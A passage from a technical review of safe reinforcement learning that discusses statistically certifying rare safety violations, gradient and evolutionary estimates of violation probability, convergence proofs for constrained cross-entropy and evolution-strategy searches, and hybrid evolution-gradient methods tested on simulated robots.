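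The remedy is to test the winner on fresh rollouts. The 459-rollout calculation is then valid again, because the policy was fixed before those rollouts were run. If the winner fails, the designer will probably resume the search and test another candidate, and each further test adds a chance of up to 1% of accepting an unsafe policy.

The union bound deals with this. It states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. To keep the total chance of a wrong approval at 1% over ten attempts, each attempt can have a 0.1% chance of wrong approval, which requires 688 clean rollouts. Allowing ten attempts instead of one therefore makes each successful test only 50% longer. Failed attempts are usually short because the test can stop at the first violation, which takes 20 rollouts on average for a policy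 with a violation probability of 0.05.

A designer who doesn't know how many attempts there will be can give attempt $k$ a share $1/(k(k+1))$ of the total allowance, because these shares never add up to more than 1. The first attempt then needs 528 clean rollouts, the tenth 926 and the hundredth 1,376.

Retesting only the winner takes far fewer rollouts than certifying the whole population. Under the same bound, each of 1,000 candidates would need 1,146 clean rollouts for the result to hold for whichever one ranks first. If most of them passed, this would take about a million rollouts, compared with 20,000 to evaluate the original generation plus 459 to retest its winner.

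### The signal fades as policies become safer

Retesting protects the final decision, but the search still has to find a safe policy. Recording only whether each rollout had a violation becomes less informative as the policies get safer. A generation of 100 policies with 20 rollouts each uses 2,000 rollouts. If the violation probability is 20%, the generation produces about 400 violations, enough to separate the worse policies from the better ones. If it is 0.1%, the generation produces about two, which is too few to separate them.

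At least 97 or 98 of the 100 policies then typically have identical safety records, and the others differ mostly through bad luck. If the limit is 0.0005, none of the policies is feasible, but feasible-first ranking would still treat nearly all of them as feasible and sort them by return, which can favour the riskier ones.

The rarer violations are, the more rollouts it takes to tell which of two policies is safer, even if one is always twice as likely to violate safety as the other. If their violation probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2, about 70 rollouts each are enough to put them in the right order 95% of the time. For 0.01 and 0.02, it takes about 800 each, and for 0.001 and 0.002, about 8,000.

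### Getting more out of the rollouts

The obvious response is resampling, or running each policy more times and averaging the results. This is slow because halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. In *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022) used a version that adds little computation, on test problems with two variables and noisy scores. Whenever their evolutionary algorithm evaluated the same candidate again, it averaged all of that candidate's scores. This corrects a lucky score only if the candidate comes up again. A search that adds noise to every weight of a neural network almost never produces the same policy twice, so it would have to rerun its surviving policies deliberately.

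Racing starts every policy with a few rollouts and drops a policy as soon as its record looks bad enough. Suppose 95 of 100 policies violate in 20% of rollouts and the other five in 1%. If each policy runs for up to 100 rollouts but is dropped at its third violation, the bad ones last about 15 rollouts on average, and the generation needs about 1,900 rollouts instead of 10,000. However, each good policy has an 8% chance of being dropped, and someone has to choose the cut-off. Racing saves few rollouts once all the policies are fairly safe, because hardly any are dropped.

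Common random numbers also reduce the number of rollouts needed. The designer tests all candidates on the same starting layouts with the same random disturbances, so no policy can rank higher because it got easier layouts. In the most favourable case, the riskier policy violates on every layout where the safer one does, and on some others as well, so the comparison can fail only through a tie. For violation probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, 29 shared layouts then give a 95% chance that at least one separates the two policies, compared with about 70 layouts per policy when the layouts are separate. For probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002, it still takes about 3,000 shared layouts. Policies can adapt to the particular layouts used, so the designer should change them every generation and use new ones for the final test.

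If violations are too rare to rank policies by, the designer can make the scenarios harder, with narrower gaps, more hazards or noisier sensors. But the search then selects policies by their violation probability in hard scenarios, and a policy that does very well in narrow gaps may still be unsafe on an open floor.

Importance sampling corrects for the change. Suppose 1% of the layouts a robot will meet contain a narrow gap, and a policy violates in a tenth of those and in none of the others. Its violation probability is 0.001, and 2,000 ordinary rollouts contain about two violations. If the designer makes half the layouts narrow, 2,000 rollouts contain about 100. Narrow layouts are now 50 times too common, so each violation in one counts as only 1/50:

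$$\frac{100 \times \tfrac{1}{50}}{2{,}000} = 0.001.$$

With the same number of rollouts, the typical error falls from about 70% of the true value to about 10%. But the designer must know how common each kind of layout really is and guess correctly which kinds are dangerous. If 99% of the test layouts are narrow, open ones are 99 times rarer than in reality. A single violation on an open floor then adds about 0.05 to the estimate, fifty times the probability the designer was trying to measure. Different policies also fail in different places, so the same choice of layouts may give good estimates for some candidates and very wrong ones for others.

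The last option is to replace the yes-or-no answer with a graded one, such as the robot's smallest distance to any hazard during the rollout. Rollouts without a violation then also help rank policies. A policy that clears the hazards by 30 centimetres ranks above one that clears them by 2, even if neither ever touches one. But a policy with a larger average clearance can still be more likely to violate the constraint. A policy that always passes at 2 centimetres is safer than one that averages 30 and occasionally hits a hazard, yet a search that ranks by average clearance would choose the second. A graded measure is therefore more useful for guiding the search than for approving its result.

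### How noise gives a yes-or-no answer a slope

As in the earlier example with one weight, an evolution strategy gets a slope from yes-or-no results by averaging over noisy copies of the policy. Let $V(\theta)$ be 1 if a rollout with weights $\theta$ contains a violation and 0 otherwise. With $\sigma$ again the size of the noise and $\epsilon$ the random vector, the smoothed violation probability and its slope are

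$$p_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[V(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\big], \qquad \nabla p_\sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big].$$

The average also covers the random events in the rollouts. The second formula works because changing $\theta$ shifts the bell curve from which the copies are drawn. The slope measures how the share of unsafe copies changes as the curve shifts, so the formula allows $V$ to jump from 0 to 1. To reduce violations, the search moves $\theta$ in the direction opposite to the slope.

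For example, suppose a single weight sets how far from the centre of a hazard the robot passes, and the hazard has a radius of 1. Without noise, the violation probability is 1 at any distance below 1 and 0 at any distance above it. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a policy that aims for a distance of 1.5 has a smoothed violation probability of 16%, and one that aims for 1.6 has 11.5%, so the smoothed estimate favours the larger distance.

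Smoothing doesn't solve the problem of rare events. At a distance of 2.5, only 0.13% of the copies enter the hazard, so most generations give the search no direction. Raising $\sigma$ to 1 increases this to 6.7%, but the estimate then applies to a noisier set of policies. Even with $\sigma = 0.5$, a robot that aims for a distance of 1.1 never touches the hazard without noise, while 42% of its noisy copies do. Curcio and colleagues note that the smoothed objective becomes an accurate approximation of the original as $\sigma$ becomes small. $\sigma$ is therefore another parameter to set, and it affects which violation probability the search reduces.

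### A policy gradient for the same probability

Gradient methods can use the same trick with the noise in the actions. If a policy chooses its actions at random, a small change in its weights changes the probability of each action smoothly, even when the result of a rollout is a yes or no. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used this to derive what they believe is the first explicit gradient for the probability that a whole rollout stays safe:

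$$\nabla_\theta \Pr(\text{safe}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,G \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)\Big].$$

Here $S_t$ and $A_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $\pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$ is the probability of choosing that action, and $G$ is 1 if every step was safe and 0 otherwise. After a safe rollout, the update makes every action in it more likely. The proof works through the rollout step by step. The environment's response to a given action doesn't depend on the weights, so the derivative applies only to the action probabilities. The derivative of a probability equals that probability times the derivative of its logarithm, which gives the sum in the formula.

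This weakens the claim that violation probability needs black-box search. Any method that can use policy gradients can, in principle, optimise it directly.

The estimate has a serious weakness, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. It is zero after every unsafe rollout, so a policy that almost always fails rarely gets an update from the safety term. It also has trouble at the other extreme. Averaged over all rollouts, the sum of the log-probability gradients is zero, so the formula is equivalent to

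$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-G)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)\Big].$$

The slope depends entirely on how the actions in unsafe rollouts differ from the usual ones. At a violation probability of 0.001, the useful information comes from one rollout in a thousand, and the other 999 add noise that cancels only on average.

In the 2022 experiment, a policy moved a point across a ten-by-ten map with five circular obstacles by choosing its two-dimensional velocity. The reward was the negative squared distance to the goal, and the policy had a grid of 1,681 adjustable functions. With a fixed weight of 6 on the probability of staying safe, it learned a safe route from one corner region to another in 40,000 rollouts. Chen and colleagues then tried weights between 0.5 and 14 and measured safety as the share of 1,000 test rollouts without a violation. Higher weights gave safer policies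 with lower returns, and the slowest setting needed two million training rollouts. The method correctly optimised the probability of staying safe, but it still needed a penalty weight.

*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) describes a second version that adjusts the weight according to measured safety instead of keeping it fixed. To reduce noise, it also replaces part of the yes-or-no result with an estimate of the probability of staying safe from the next step onwards. A rollout that goes wrong at step 15 can then still provide information about the earlier steps. In the navigation task, the algorithm computed this estimate by passing the distance to the nearest obstacle through an S-shaped curve, whose position and steepness it fitted to actual outcomes. Calibrating this graded measure to the probability of interest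 avoids some of the arbitrariness of ranking by distance.

On a similar map, the original and improved gradients both approached a target of 95% safe rollouts during 250,000 training rollouts, in five runs each. The improved version did so faster and with less variation. The proof that its variance is lower leaves out the log-probability gradients, and Chen and colleagues call the claim about the full estimate an intuition, so the support for that claim is mainly experimental.

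They also tested a simulated lunar lander that had to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout the landing. Over ten training runs with 200 test landings each, the share of landings that kept to the limit was:

| Training method | Landings within the speed limit |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Expected-cost constraint | 89.0% |
| Original probability gradient | 93.3% |
| Improved probability gradient | 95.3% |

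The improved version had a return close to the unconstrained lander's, but nearly one landing in twenty still broke the limit. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about violation probabilities of 0.01 or 0.001, where the signal is much weaker.

In Safety Gym's first Goal task, the improved gradient also beat an expected-cost method, with safety scores of 94.3% against 89.4% for Point and 99.1% against 89.4% for Car. It is less clear what these scores measure. With ten policies evaluated five times each, the scores would be multiples of 2% if each evaluation were one rollout marked safe or unsafe, but they are not. They may instead be shares of safe steps, which is not the quantity the method optimises.

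Results on longer tasks show why Chen and Paternain began rewarding runs of safe steps. They compared this approach with constraints on expected cost and on violation probability in six simulated tasks. Each rollout had 200 steps, and the target was 95% safe rollouts. Each cell gives the average return, then the share of safe rollouts.

| Robot and task | Expected cost | Violation probability | Short runs of safe steps |
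|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, Run | 374; 60% | 3; 61% | 380; 87% |
| Car, Run | 241; 56% | 71; 87% | 230; 88% |
| Ball, Circle | 103; 63% | 18; 81% | 143; 84% |
| Car, Circle | 55; 75% | 27; 96% | 64; 82% |
| Ball, Reach | 0.93; 66% | −0.66; 76% | 1.48; 80% |
| Car, Reach | 1.18; 89% | 0.01; 97% | 1.69; 88% |

Directly constraining the violation probability gave the lowest return in all six tasks and met the safety target in only two. Rewarding short runs of safe steps balanced return and safety better, but never met the target.

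An evolution strategy might do better under these conditions, since the noise in its estimate need not grow with the number of steps. But this advantage on long tasks remains theoretical. None of the three papers compares the probability gradient with an evolutionary method, and black-box search also has to find its direction among all the network's weights from the same rare violations.

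## Convergence proofs and what they guarantee

A convergence proof describes where a search ends up if it runs forever. Two methods that select policies by reward and safety have such proofs: a version of the cross-entropy method and an evolution strategy that can stay in place instead of taking a step. Both limit an average over rollouts. A violation probability is such an average, since it is the expected value of a yes-or-no cost, but it is less obvious whether it meets the conditions of the proofs.

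### The constrained cross-entropy method

Wen and Topcu (2018), in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, changed how the cross-entropy method chooses its elites, the sampled policies used to refit its sampling distribution. If there are enough feasible policies to fill the elite set, the elites are the feasible policies with the highest returns. Otherwise, they are the sampled policies with the lowest cost, regardless of return.

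In an invented example, a policy has a single weight, the clearance in centimetres at which the robot aims to pass a hazard. The limit on violation probability is 0.05, and three of every ten policies become elites.

| Policy | Clearance (cm) | Return | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2 | 98 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 4 | 95 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 5 | 93 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 7 | 90 | 0.22 |
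| 6 | 8 | 88 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 10 | 84 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 12 | 80 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 15 | 70 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 18 | 60 | 0.02 |

Only policies 9 and 10 meet the limit, so the elites are the three safest policies, 8, 9 and 10. The new centre of the distribution is their average clearance, weighted by return:

$$\frac{80\cdot 12 + 70\cdot 15 + 60\cdot 18}{80+70+60} \approx 14.7.$$

The old centre was about 8.1. A learning rate usually slows the move, and a rate of 0.5 would put the new centre at 11.4. A similar average of the squared weights sets the new spread.

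Suppose seven of the next ten policies meet the limit. The elites are now the three of those seven that earn the most reward, and these pass closest to the hazard. From here on, the search favors policies near the limit, and a policy slightly over it can easily be selected as an elite if it happens to have few recorded violations.

These elites are always the top three in Deb's feasible-first ranking. With only two feasible policies, that ranking also puts those two first and the least unsafe of the others third. Wen and Topcu's contribution was to combine this kind of selection with a sampling distribution and prove a convergence result for the combination.

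### What the differential equation proves

Let $\eta$ stand for the averages that describe the distribution, which in the example is just its centre. Let $g(\eta)$ be the weighted average of the elites minus the current average, or $14.7 - 8.1 = 6.6$ in the first generation. Each update moves $\eta$ by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction $g(\eta)$, plus some error because the generation is only a sample. If the steps shrink and the errors average out, the search follows the smooth path given by

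$$\frac{d\eta}{dt} = g(\eta).$$

The proof requires step sizes that tend to zero slowly enough that their sum is infinite, which lets the search travel any distance. The number of policies per generation must keep growing. Returns must be bounded and positive, costs must be bounded, and $g$ must be continuous. The proof also relies on the estimates of return and cost converging to their true values. Sampling more policies does not improve the estimates for any one policy, so if the cost is a violation probability, the number of rollouts per policy would have to grow too.

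Under these conditions, Wen and Topcu prove that the search converges with probability 1 to a set of points to which solutions of the differential equation keep returning, possibly with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. The search could therefore circle forever within this set. If the resting points of the equation, where $g(\eta) = 0$, are all isolated, the search converges to one of them, which may be only a local optimum.

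The search can converge to an unsafe policy if every small change to that policy makes its violations worse, even when all the policies it samples are over the limit. The convergence conditions also keep the spread of the distribution above zero, so the search converges to a range of policies rather than to a single policy, and some of them may be unsafe even when the one at the centre is safe.

In the hazard example, suppose we hold the spread fixed and a clearance of 14 centimetres just meets the limit. Once enough policies are feasible, the elites are the 30% of all policies that lie just above 14 centimetres. The centre stops moving when it is in the middle of this band, which leaves about 35% of the sampled policies below 14 centimetres and therefore infeasible. If a designer deploys the policy at the centre, it is feasible here, but a policy drawn at random from the converged distribution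 has about a 35% chance of being infeasible.

The theorem covers violation probability. The cost can be any function of a complete rollout, including a yes-or-no indicator of whether a violation occurred, and a probability is always bounded. The state doesn't have to record past violations.

### Four navigation tests

Wen and Topcu tested the method on a simulated robot that could sense only its surroundings and the direction of the goal. Each rollout lasted 30 steps, and the policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 30 units. The four tests combined a goal region and a bad region on the floor in different ways.

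| Test | What the search maximised | What the constraint required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reward for time in the goal and in a strip of floor | Reach the goal in at least half of rollouts |
| 2 | Closest distance to the bad region | Reach the goal in at least half of rollouts |
| 3 | Closest distance to the bad region | At least five steps in the goal on average |
| 4 | Same as test 1 | Reach the goal without entering the bad region in at least half of rollouts |

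Some of these quantities, such as the closest distance to the bad region during a rollout, are non-Markovian, meaning that they depend on the history of the rollout and not just on the current state and action. This distance cannot be written as a sum of single-step rewards, which is awkward for a gradient method that works step by step but not for black-box search.

Three of the four constraints are limits on a probability, but only test 4's constraint concerns avoiding the bad region, and it still allows a policy to fail half the time. In tests 2 and 3, safety is the objective and reaching the goal is the constraint.

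Wen and Topcu ran each of four tests five times, starting the search from random policies that violated the constraint. Their method found feasible policies in all four tests. CPO, the constrained gradient method from the earlier Safety Gym comparison, either needed many more rollouts to find a feasible policy or converged to an infeasible one, especially when the constraint was non-Markovian. TRPO, which ignored the constraint, did not satisfy it.

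They repeated test 1 with feasible starting policies. Both CPO and the cross-entropy method soon left the feasible region. CPO then behaved much as it had from an infeasible start, but the cross-entropy method returned faster than before.

In test 4, again with a feasible start, TRPO with a fixed penalty weight of 100 produced policies that either broke the constraint or satisfied it by a wide margin. The cross-entropy method earned more reward than any feasible policy that TRPO or CPO found. Its results are averages over its distribution of policies, so some of those policies may have exceeded the limit even when the average did not.

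Averaging the elites required positive weights, which caused another problem. Where an objective $J$ could be zero or negative, Wen and Topcu replaced it with $e^J$. In tests 2 and 3, $J$ is 30 times the closest distance to the bad region. A policy that always stays 0.1 units away scores $e^3 \approx 20$. One that touches the edge in half its rollouts and stays 0.2 units away in the others has the same average distance, but scores $(1 + e^6)/2 \approx 202$. The exponential scores the policy with more variable clearance higher, which is strange for a measure of safety. It also makes the choice of winning policies depend on the factor of 30, another number set by hand.

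NIPS 2018 accepted the paper and published three mostly favourable reviews of the submitted version. One reviewer, who had not checked the proof in detail, said the analysis looked rigorous. The main complaint was that all the experiments used a single task, and one reviewer asked for results on the simulated robots from the original CPO paper.

The same reviewer asked why Wen and Topcu had not used an adjustable penalty weight. An ordinary cross-entropy search could optimise the penalised return while a slower update adjusted the weight, and existing convergence proofs for the unconstrained method could then supply much of the proof. This is a good question, and the comparison with a fixed weight of 100 doesn't answer it. Wen and Topcu acknowledge that their method should need more data than gradient methods, especially for high-dimensional systems. They suggest using it for low-level policies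 that pursue intermediate goals set by a high-level policy.

### An evolution strategy that can refuse a step

A standard evolution strategy moves after every generation, whether or not the move helps. Diouane, Lucchi and Patil (2022), in *A Globally Convergent Evolutionary Strategy for Stochastic Constrained Optimization*, added a test. Their search combines the best noisy copies of the current policy into a direction and tries a step of size $\sigma$ that way. Written for a return $R$, a cost $C$ and a cost limit $d$, it accepts the new policy only if

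$$R_{\text{new}} \ge R_{\text{old}} + \frac{\kappa}{2}\sigma^2 \quad\text{and}\quad C_{\text{new}} \le d + \varepsilon_c\,\sigma.$$

The search has only estimates of $R_{\text{new}}$, $R_{\text{old}}$ and $C_{\text{new}}$. The designer chooses the limit $d$ and the positive constants $\kappa$ and $\varepsilon_c$. When the search accepts a step, it multiplies $\sigma$ by a factor $\gamma$. When it rejects a step, it keeps the old policy and divides $\sigma$ by $\gamma$.

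For example, let $\kappa = 1$, $\gamma = 2$ and $\sigma = 2$, and let the current policy earn 60. The search rejects a new policy that earns 61 because the required gain is 2. The step size falls to 1 and the required gain to 0.5. If the next policy earns 60.7 and its cost is acceptable, the search moves to it and doubles the step size. The search always rejects a policy over the relaxed cost limit, however much it earns.

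The required gain, known as a sufficient-decrease condition because mathematicians usually minimise, is what makes the proof work. Without noise, the argument goes like this:

1. Every accepted step raises the return by at least $\kappa\sigma^2/2$. The return can't rise forever, so accepted steps must become small. Rejections shrink $\sigma$ too, so it tends to zero.
2. Suppose the search settles near a policy but keeps trying a permitted direction in which the return still rises at a rate $s$. A small step gains about $s\sigma$, which is more than $\kappa\sigma^2/2$ whenever $\sigma$ is below $2s/\kappa$.
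3. The search would therefore accept such steps and enlarge $\sigma$, which contradicts the first point. No such direction can remain.

Noise in the return estimates can make a bad step look good. Diouane and colleagues require both estimates to be within $\varepsilon_f\sigma^2$ of the true returns with probability $p$ above one half, where $\varepsilon_f$ is less than $\kappa/4$. Two errors of that size add up to less than the required gain, so a step accepted when both estimates are this accurate improves the true return. Further conditions on $p$ and the variance of the estimates ensure that occasional bad steps don't undo this progress on average.

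These conditions become expensive as the steps shrink. If the return of a single rollout has variance $v$, averaging $N$ rollouts gives the required accuracy when

$$N \ge \frac{16v}{\varepsilon_f^2\sigma^4}\ln\frac{2}{1-p}.$$

Halving the step size takes 16 times as many rollouts. If 10 rollouts are enough at a step size of 1, it takes 160 at 1/2 and 40,960 at 1/8.

### The gap in the safety condition

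The proof is stricter about errors in the safety cost, which must stay within $\varepsilon_c\sigma$ with probability one. This is a problem when the cost is a violation probability estimated from rollouts. If a policy violates in 20% of rollouts, $n$ rollouts contain no violation with probability $0.8^n$, and the estimate is then wrong by 0.2. With 100 rollouts, this probability is about two in ten billion, but it isn't zero for any finite $n$, so no finite number of rollouts satisfies the condition once $\varepsilon_c\sigma$ falls below 0.2.

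The theorem allows the constraint to be a violation probability, or the expected value of a cost that varies randomly between rollouts, but it doesn't cover estimates of either from a finite number of rollouts. Using more rollouts as the steps shrink would make large estimation errors increasingly rare, so a proof that tolerates them may well be possible. Diouane and colleagues already allow such errors in the return.

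Where the condition holds, the result is stronger than Wen and Topcu's. If the policy weights stay bounded, some sequence of the accepted policies converges to a feasible one. The search must start from a policy within the relaxed limit, so it can't start from a badly unsafe one.

"Globally convergent" in the title means that the search converges even from a starting point far from the solution. It converges to a stationary point, which may not be the best policy. At a stationary point, no direction that the search keeps trying and the constraint permits improves the return to first order. A policy that makes a robot stand still could be such a point if small changes to its weights don't increase the return.

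### Tests of the evolution strategy

The first experiments with this strategy constrained the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, rather than its safety. They kept entropy between two bounds and added an entropy bonus to the return that the search maximized. On ten simulated control tasks, with ten runs each, the strategy did as well as or better than the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues and a newer variant, ASEBO. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, it did worse without the bonus and the bounds, so its advantage there came partly from encouraging varied actions and not only from the acceptance test.

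The second set used limits on expected cost. It included two simple control tasks (balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car up a hill) and three Safety Gym tasks with the usual limit of 25. Over ten runs each, the strategy slightly exceeded the limits early on but ended below them on all five. CPO did not stay below the limits. On Safety Gym's button-pressing task, its average cost was between 61 and 83 for all six settings that Diouane and colleagues tried. Two methods with adjustable penalty weights kept the cost low but earned less on three of the tasks.

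A smaller experiment varied the cost limit, with five runs for each value:

| Task | Cost limit | Average cost | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 5 | 2.9 | 94.9 |
| Car on a hill | 15 | 3.8 | 95.1 |
| Car on a hill | 20 | 3.1 | 94.6 |
| Pole on a cart | 15 | 7.8 | 227.1 |
| Pole on a cart | 20 | 7.1 | 213.3 |
| Pole on a cart | 35 | 14.1 | 229.7 |

Diouane and colleagues conclude that the method isn't very sensitive to the limit. But the limit may have hardly mattered, since the average cost was well below it every time. If so, the experiment is a weak test of how the search behaves when more return would require more risk.

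The version they tested also used policy gradients from the previous 20 updates to decide where to look for better policies, so it wasn't a pure black-box search. The proof still applies because it doesn't depend on where the search directions come from, but we can't conclude from the results that random search would have done as well.

A penalty weight also remained in the objective, alongside the cost limit. Changing this weight from 0.0001 to 0.0002 made no significant difference, but raising it to 0.1 could change the behaviour substantially. The designer also has to choose $\kappa$, $\varepsilon_c$, $\gamma$, the starting step size and the amount of noise.

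### Stopping before infinity

Neither theorem gives the number of generations needed to get close to its limit, and Diouane and colleagues leave convergence rates to future work. Every real search stops before reaching the limit, and Wen and Topcu's theorem does not bound the violations of a policy taken from an unfinished search.

Diouane and colleagues' conditions imply a bound on how far an accepted policy's true cost can exceed the limit. The policy's estimated cost is at most $\varepsilon_c\sigma$ above the limit, and the estimate is wrong by at most the same amount, so the true cost is at most $2\varepsilon_c\sigma$ above it. But this bound depends on the accuracy condition that random rollouts can't meet. It also doesn't apply to the noisy copies and rejected policies. The search has to run these before it knows how unsafe they are, which could cause damage on a physical robot.

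Some evidence about finite searches comes from planning, where the cross-entropy method chooses a short sequence of actions instead of a policy. In *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) used almost the same selection rule. They trained four or five neural networks to predict how the robot's surroundings would change, and judged each plan by the worst prediction at each step. If every plan looked unsafe, the search kept those with the lowest predicted cost.

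During the first 10,000 training steps on Safety Gym's first Goal task, the Point robot had 16 violations on average over three runs. With a planner that used the same models but instead applied a large penalty, it had 184. On the harder second Goal task, the averages were 231 and 746. The reward was slightly lower. These violation counts don't give the probability that a rollout contains a violation.

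Wen and Topcu's method was also the feasible-first search that never reached the goal in the earlier lane example. In October 2026, Roldan Sanchez and colleagues compared it with their own method, TierCEM, which ranks constraints by priority. They used a harder task, in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block towards a goal. A forbidden zone again obstructed the lane, but there was a narrow set of safe routes.

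With 1,200 sampled action sequences per iteration and exact simulation, Wen and Topcu's method left the block an average of 21 pixels from the goal and broke each constraint in less than 0.5% of steps. TierCEM got the block equally close, but it gave the lane constraint the lowest priority and broke it in 65% of steps. The older method was clearly better here, since it found a safe route and TierCEM got no closer by breaking the lane constraint.

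The result reversed when the goal was farther away. At the two greater distances, Wen and Topcu's method left the block 56 and 88 pixels from the goal, compared with 16 and 31 for TierCEM. In another experiment, with a learned model instead of exact simulation, the errors were 105 and 58 pixels. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues attribute the older method's difficulty to its use of only 300 samples, which often contained no safe sequence that completed the task. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed the model as well as the number of samples.

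More samples don't always help. In the lane example, TierCEM reached the goal in two of ten runs with 1,200 samples and an initial variance setting of 0.75. With 4,800 samples, it never reached the goal. With 1,200 samples and a variance setting of 1, it reached the goal in all ten runs. TierCEM has no convergence proof, and it selects on the size of the worst violation in a planned sequence, not on violation probability. It replaces penalty weights with priorities, but the initial variance still has to be tuned.

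Roldan Sanchez and colleagues also tested the planner with inaccurate information. Noise in the measured distance to the constraints made TierCEM so cautious that it never reached the goal. When the distances were exact but the planner's model had an 80% error in speed, TierCEM reached the goal and violated the constraints in three of five runs.

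## Robot navigation and locomotion in simulation: evolution combined with gradient learning

Several researchers have combined gradient methods, which learn from every step of a rollout, with evolutionary search, which can select policies on any safety measure. The gradient method trains a policy as usual, while the evolutionary search either generates safer candidates to replace it or provides more varied experience for the gradient method to learn from.

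When a hybrid of evolution and gradient learning does well, either part may explain the result. Ablation experiments, which leave out one component at a time, help show how much each contributes.

### Replacing the policy with a safer copy

Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2022), in *Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots with PPO on reward alone and regularly paused to look for a safer version of the current policy. They call this Safety-Oriented Search. Each search goes like this:

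1. Copy the current policy several times and add noise to the weights of every copy except one.
2. Run all the copies and record the average return and average cost of each.
3. Keep the unchanged copy, along with any noisy copy that earned at least as much at no higher cost.
4. From these, choose the one that makes the fewest wrong decisions in a separate test.
5. Continue PPO training from that policy.

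In an invented example, the search might produce these results:

| Policy | Average return | Average cost | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 20 | 40 | 14% |
| Copy 1 | 21 | 32 | 12% |
| Copy 2 | 20 | 38 | 9% |
| Copy 3 | 19.5 | 5 | 4% |
| Copy 4 | 26 | 41 | 15% |

Copies 1 and 2 pass the comparison of return and cost, and the search selects copy 2 because it makes fewer wrong decisions. Copy 3 would cut the cost by almost 90%, but the search rejects it because its return is 2.5% lower.

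The method therefore selects first on expected cost and then on wrong decisions, and it needs neither a penalty weight nor a cost limit. But the designer cannot set a particular level of safety or give up a little return for a much safer policy. PPO does not use the cost in its updates, so it may raise the cost again between searches.

Marchesini and colleagues argue that in the worst case the method performs as well as plain PPO, because it would never replace the policy. This is true only if the measurements of return and cost are accurate. If ten noisy copies are all exactly as good as the original, and the errors in return and cost are independent, at least one copy will seem to match or beat the original on both measures about 73% of the time. Measurement error can also cause a slightly worse copy to replace a better policy, so the designer must choose the number of rollouts per copy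 carefully.

### Scaling the noise by unsafe states

Adding the same amount of noise to every weight often ruins a neural network, because its output depends much more on some weights than on others. Safety-Oriented Search adapts an earlier remedy, which divides the noise on each weight by the weight's influence on the output. During training, it stores the states in which the robot incurred a cost. For each weight $\theta_i$, it then computes a sensitivity $\omega_i$, which is the average size of

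$$\left|\frac{\partial y_j(s)}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

over a sample of unsafe states $s$ and all the network's outputs $y_j$. The change to the weight is

$$\delta_i = \frac{G_i}{\max(\omega_i,\,\omega')},$$

where $G_i$ is ordinary random noise and $\omega'$ is a lower bound that the designer chooses.

For example, if the noise is 0.02, a weight with a sensitivity of 2 changes by 0.01, and a weight with a sensitivity of 0.1 changes by 0.2. Either change moves the output by about 0.02 in an unsafe state. A weight with a sensitivity of 0.0001 would change by 200, but a lower bound of 0.01 on the sensitivity reduces that to 2.

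The formula controls how much the robot's actions change in unsafe states, but not whether they become safer. The noise is as likely to turn the robot towards a hazard as away from it, so any improvement has to come from selection. The scaling could also disrupt behaviour elsewhere, because it makes the largest changes to weights that hardly matter near hazards, and some of those weights may matter a great deal on open floor.

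Marchesini and colleagues plotted the actions of a policy and its mutated versions during the first search. Scaled noise left the distribution of actions similar to the original, while ordinary noise changed it drastically.

### Estimating wrong decisions from samples

The separate test in step 4 uses three rules that Marchesini and colleagues wrote by hand. If a hazard is too close in front, the robot must turn or reverse. If hazards are too close in front and on the right, it must turn left or reverse. The third rule is the same for hazards in front and on the left, with a right turn instead. Each rule describes a region of possible sensor readings and the actions allowed there. The violation metric $v$ is the share of that region in which the network chooses a forbidden action.

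Formal verification can calculate this share by passing whole ranges of inputs through the network. For instance, if a unit multiplies one input by 2 and another by −1 and adds the results, and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, its output must lie between −1 and 2. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives bounds on the robot's action. If the bounds include both allowed and forbidden actions, the software can divide the input ranges into smaller pieces and repeat the calculation on each. This method is reliable but slow, and would have stretched a training run from a couple of hours to more than 48.

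Safety-Oriented Search instead runs the network on a sample of inputs and uses the lowest and highest outputs as estimated bounds. This was more than 73 times faster. With 60 samples, the estimate differed from the formal result by less than 0.5%. A version that used only unsafe states from the robot's own experience performed about as well and took half the time.

Sampling loses the guarantee. If the network makes the wrong choice in 1% of a region, 60 random inputs from it will miss every error about 55% of the time. Such misses matter less when ranking policies during training than when approving one.

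A larger problem is that $v$ is a share of inputs, while a violation probability is a share of rollouts. A robot that always turns away from nearby hazards could have a $v$ of zero and still hit something in every rollout because it drives too fast. Another might choose wrongly in a tenth of the region but never get close enough to a hazard to hit it. The rules covered 98.7% of the unsafe states that the robots visited, so they were at least relevant where costs arose.

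Someone also has to write the rules and decide what "too close" means. Marchesini and colleagues found this difficult for Doggo, the four-legged robot, without knowing how its legs move, so they left the test out for that robot.

### Results in Safety Gym

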